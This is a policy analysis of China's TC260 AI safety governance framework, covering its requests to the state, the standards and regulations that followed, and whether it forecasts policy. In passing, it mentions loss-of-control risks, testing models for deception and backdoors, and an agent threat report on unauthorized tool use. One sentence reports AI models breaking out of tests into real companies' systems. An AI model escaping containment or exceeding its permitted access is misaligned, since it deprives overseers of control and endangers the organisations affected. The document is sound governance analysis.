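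The framework matters in practice, because a developer who needs the CAC's approval to launch a chatbot has good reason to read a document whose drafting the CAC guided. But while regulators can use it to judge developers, nobody uses it to judge the regulators. AGORA classifies Framework 1.0 as applying mainly to the private sector rather than to government. The authorities' "commitments" in the framework are therefore closer to statements of intent, and the main consequence of dropping one is embarrassment.

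Officials could face some embarrassment because they have publicly endorsed the project. According to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*, Gao Lin, head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, called Framework 1.0 one of the year's "landmark achievements" in AI governance. State media also tend to credit the government as a whole. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) says the Chinese government drafted Framework 2.0, and China Daily says the government issued Framework 3.0.

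### What TC260 asks of the state

Much of the framework is advice to developers and users. The requests to the state are mostly in a chapter on governance measures. In Framework 1.0, TC260 wants the authorities to:

- grade AI systems by risk, and register those that pass a computing threshold or work in certain sectors
- make AI services traceable, for example by labelling AI output
- track safety incidents, share information about them and prepare emergency responses
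- advance research on explainability
- cooperate with other countries on safety standards

DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) interprets the registration proposal as a possible easing of current requirements. In the law firm's view, existing practice requires official approval for every AI system, which strictly speaking makes all systems hosted overseas illegal in China. Under the proposal, only systems above a threshold or in chosen sectors would need approval. TC260 left the thresholds and sectors to be decided later.

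In their analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Sheehan and Singer single out Framework 2.0's call for "establishing an AI safety assessment system". They think good testing will be critical if China wants to make frontier AI safer without heavy-handed regulation, but they note that the science of measuring AI safety is immature everywhere.

In Framework 3.0, TC260 devotes a section to regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new technology under a regulator's supervision, with some tolerance for mistakes. TC260 also calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control at all times. This is a direct but very broad request for state action on loss of control.

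According to the state broadcaster CCTV, Framework 3.0 has government departments concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and evaluation, while companies build safety into every stage of a product from design to retirement. In a longer text of the television interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter adds that the framework sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models. These red lines apply to users and have no more legal force than the rest of the document.

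The framework sets few deadlines and rarely names a responsible body. In the governance chapter of Framework 1.0, TC260 repeatedly writes "we should" without specifying which agency should act or when. The principles of Framework 3.0 do name one organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, as a platform for international work. They contain no date, only the hope that a global governance framework will emerge soon. This is partly because TC260 is a standards committee and can't give ministries orders.

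### What followed

These are the main measures since Framework 1.0:

| Date | Measure | Whom it binds | Frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | TC260's draft list of 24 current and planned standards | Nobody | Includes loss of control and cyber misuse |
| March 2025 | Labelling rules for AI-generated content | AI services and online platforms | No |
| April 2025 | Three national standards on generative AI security | Nobody officially, but chatbot providers in practice | No |
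| September 2025 | TC260's emergency response guidelines | Nobody by themselves | AI-driven cyberattacks, briefly |
| October 2025 | Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law | The state, in general terms | None by name |
| March 2026 | TC260's AI safety working group | Nobody | Its chair raised them |
| April 2026 | Regulation on AI companions | Providers of these services | No |
| Spring 2026 | TC260's report on AI agents | Nobody | Some measures against loss of control |

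The state has delivered most clearly on traceability. In March 2025, the CAC and three other agencies issued binding rules on labelling AI-generated content, and a mandatory national standard specifies how the labels should work. Both took effect in September 2025. But the CAC had published a draft of the rules on 14 September 2024, five days after Framework 1.0 came out, so officials must have started on them before TC260 published its recommendation.

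The emergency response guidelines match another item in the framework fairly well. According to Concordia AI, a company rates an incident's severity by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The four levels are general, significant, major and especially major. A mass leak of sensitive personal data, for example, would be major.

Under the guidelines, companies should also set up response teams, hold drills and monitor their models' inputs and outputs. In an incident, they may have to suspend the service or retrain the model, and they should notify regulators of significant incidents. This gives the authorities a way to hear about incidents. TC260 had also wanted information shared with others who might face the same problem, but this part seems less developed. In September 2026, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told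 CCTV that industry associations could do this.

Progress on a safety assessment system has been mixed. In February 2026, CAICT added frontier safety to its main set of AI tests, covering deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI welcomed this, particularly because CAICT's published results in 2025 had narrowed to hallucinations and coding models. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new categories, and Concordia AI couldn't tell when the rest would follow.

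Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, one of the bodies that drafted Framework 3.0, told CCTV that China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect polluted training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. Polluted data and backdoors are fairly ordinary security problems. If regulators don't yet test for them routinely, they are probably further from routinely testing whether a model would resist shutdown.

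Sandboxes existed in China before Framework 3.0, but only locally. 中金在线's *打破AI沙盒监管的区域壁垒* (2026), a commentary from that August, criticizes the fact that admission to a sandbox in one place doesn't count elsewhere in the country. It was published after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests and into real companies' systems. A regulatory sandbox wouldn't necessarily prevent that, because it is a legal arrangement and doesn't physically contain the model.

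Article 20 is the only measure in the table that writes state duties into law. Under the article, which legislators added on 28 October 2025, the government will support AI research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight. These duties overlap with several of TC260's requests. However, the article is in a chapter on support and promotion, and Concordia AI judges that it is mainly a policy signal. It creates no new obligations for developers, and it is hard to imagine how a ministry could violate it.

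### The missing standard on loss of control

TC260's most direct follow-up to Framework 1.0 was a draft list of standards from January 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that the list included some standards on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks that were already approved or in progress. TC260 also planned new standards on loss of control, alignment, risk assessment, agents and several other topics. It proposed a guide to building safety guardrails against loss of control, though Concordia AI was unsure whether anyone was writing the guide.

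In March 2025, the industry ministry's standards committee released its own draft guide to planned standards, including ones on interpretability, risk classification and agent safety, to be completed in two to three years. A few of them could still be finished on time, in 2027 or 2028. But the committee is outside the CAC, and industry standards rank below national ones.

The next three national standards, published in April 2025, had little to do with the new list. They had been drafted about a year earlier, before Framework 1.0 existed. One sets the tests for the 31 content and rights risks that developers already faced. The other two cover training data and data annotation, which is labelling the examples a model learns from.

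Concordia AI reports that the final annotation standard is stricter than the draft about fine-tuning, which must now use at least 200 examples for each risk. But the final version also cut the minimum share of annotations devoted to safety from 30% to 3%.

In March 2026, TC260 created a working group for AI safety, WG9, giving the subject more staff and status. Previously, one group had handled AI along with unrelated technologies such as quantum computing. WG9's vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a police research institute and a state centre for security testing, which connects it to several of the bodies that would have to use its standards.

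TC260 published six priorities for 2026 soon afterwards:

- grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature AI security capabilities are
- humanlike companion services
- agent safety
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

None of these is explicitly about weapons or loss of control. The guardrails item may be relevant, because TC260 had earlier proposed guardrails as its response to loss of control. But "guardrails" can also mean filters that stop a chatbot from discussing forbidden topics, so it is hard to tell from the title alone whether the item concerns loss of control.

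Work on agents has moved faster. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a 90-page TC260 report that identifies 11 threats across an agent's perception, planning, memory and action. Most are near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorized tool use. TC260 also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI takes as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

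The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. A basic security framework for agents is first on the list, and Concordia AI thinks it is the most likely to appear soon. This is much more specific than anything in the January 2025 plan, and it came after Chinese officials had become concerned about an existing agent, OpenClaw.

By late 2026, the authorities had issued standards on content, training data, annotation and labelling, but apparently no finished standard on loss of control. In April, TC260 had not yet revised its list of standards to match Framework 2.0, and five months later Framework 3.0 replaced that version. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated digest of Bloomberg and other reports, describes safety standards as still in preparation in early November. They would cover AI from development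 to deployment, and are partly a response to concern that AI could escape human control. Officials were also planning legislation, but the reports give no timetable for it or for the standards.

### Does the framework predict policy?

Given this record, the framework can be read as a preview of standards and rules to come. Sheehan and Singer lean towards this reading, as does SESEC, which expected new Chinese standards to largely follow Framework 1.0 and thought future AI legislation would probably draw on it too. Researchers at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state-backed body, also emphasised writing standards to implement the framework.

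The best evidence for this view may be the regulation on AI companions. In September 2025, TC260 warned in Framework 2.0 that people could become emotionally dependent on humanlike chatbots. The CAC published a draft regulation about three months later, in December, and issued the final version with four other agencies in April 2026. The final version bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14.

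The framework previewed the regulation but did not necessarily cause it. The CAC guided work on the framework and led work on the regulation, so it may have put a rule it was already planning into the framework. Labelling fits the same pattern.

The framework has been least reliable as a preview of regulation on frontier risks. TC260 has warned about AI escaping human control in every version since September 2024, but two years later the authorities had no binding rule on it and apparently no finished standard. Perhaps regulation is just slow here, since nobody has a well-tested method for measuring loss of control. Companion chatbots are much easier to regulate, and they had already reached millions of users. A forecaster should still put more weight on a warning in the framework when the harm is already visible and the CAC has an obvious way to act on it.

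Geopolitechs gives a more political explanation, that the yearly updates let the CAC keep its influence without new binding law while the government as a whole became more cautious. This explains why TC260 published a new version each September even though it had not finished the standards for the previous one. It also fits Article 20 and two state media articles from April 2026 that argued against a single AI law, one on the grounds that "conditions are not ripe".

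Geopolitechs's explanation seems right about frontier risks but too strong about AI policy in general. It predates the companion regulation, which is a binding rule from the CAC, and other agencies are also active. In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions finalised measures that require companies and universities to have ethics committees review AI projects before they start. The explanation is also compatible with the idea that the framework previews later rules, because the CAC would gain little influence from the framework if companies never expected any of it to become binding.

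A third approach is to look at what companies do instead of at the documents. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, promised to fund safety teams, test their models rigorously and allow more outside oversight. Concordia AI called this the strongest collective position yet from Chinese industry. CAICT then asked the companies for details of how they were carrying out the promises. A second version followed in July 2025 and added the prevention of frontier risks, according to IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025).

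Chinese AI companies have since shown some signs of action. Concordia AI's headlines from September and October 2026 include a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyber offence in Kimi. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, notes that DeepSeek's chief executive and a co-founder of Z.ai have recently spoken publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment.

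Test results are less encouraging. Concordia AI had already reported that Chinese coding models did poorly in CAICT's tests. In August 2026, it reported that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. The platform also covers foreign models, so the increase can't be attributed to Chinese models alone. In May 2026, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found that people in the Chinese industry were still focused mainly on chip restrictions, model registration, content compliance and copyright.

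Companies' conduct is the best test of whether Chinese AI is getting safer, but it is a poor test of TC260's framework because the companies might have made much the same safety promises without it. CAICT, which answers to the industry ministry, helped organise both sets of promises. Three Chinese companies have also signed the international safety commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024, which predate Framework 1.0.

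Concordia AI is closest to the first view, but is more cautious than some who hold it. It described the January 2025 list as progress towards implementing Framework 1.0 and a signal of intent on frontier risks. When a document omits those risks, Concordia notes the omission but often adds that the new procedures could cover them later. This is reasonable for the emergency guidelines, since a response team that can shut down a leaking chatbot could probably shut down a more dangerous system. But the same argument applies to almost any safety measure, and it includes no date by which a lack of progress would count against the hopeful reading.

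Concordia AI offered a firmer test in April 2026, when it wrote that a key indicator would be "whether—and when" WG9 releases an updated list of planned standards. WG9 admitted Concordia AI as a member that spring, so Concordia AI now has a part in the outcome.
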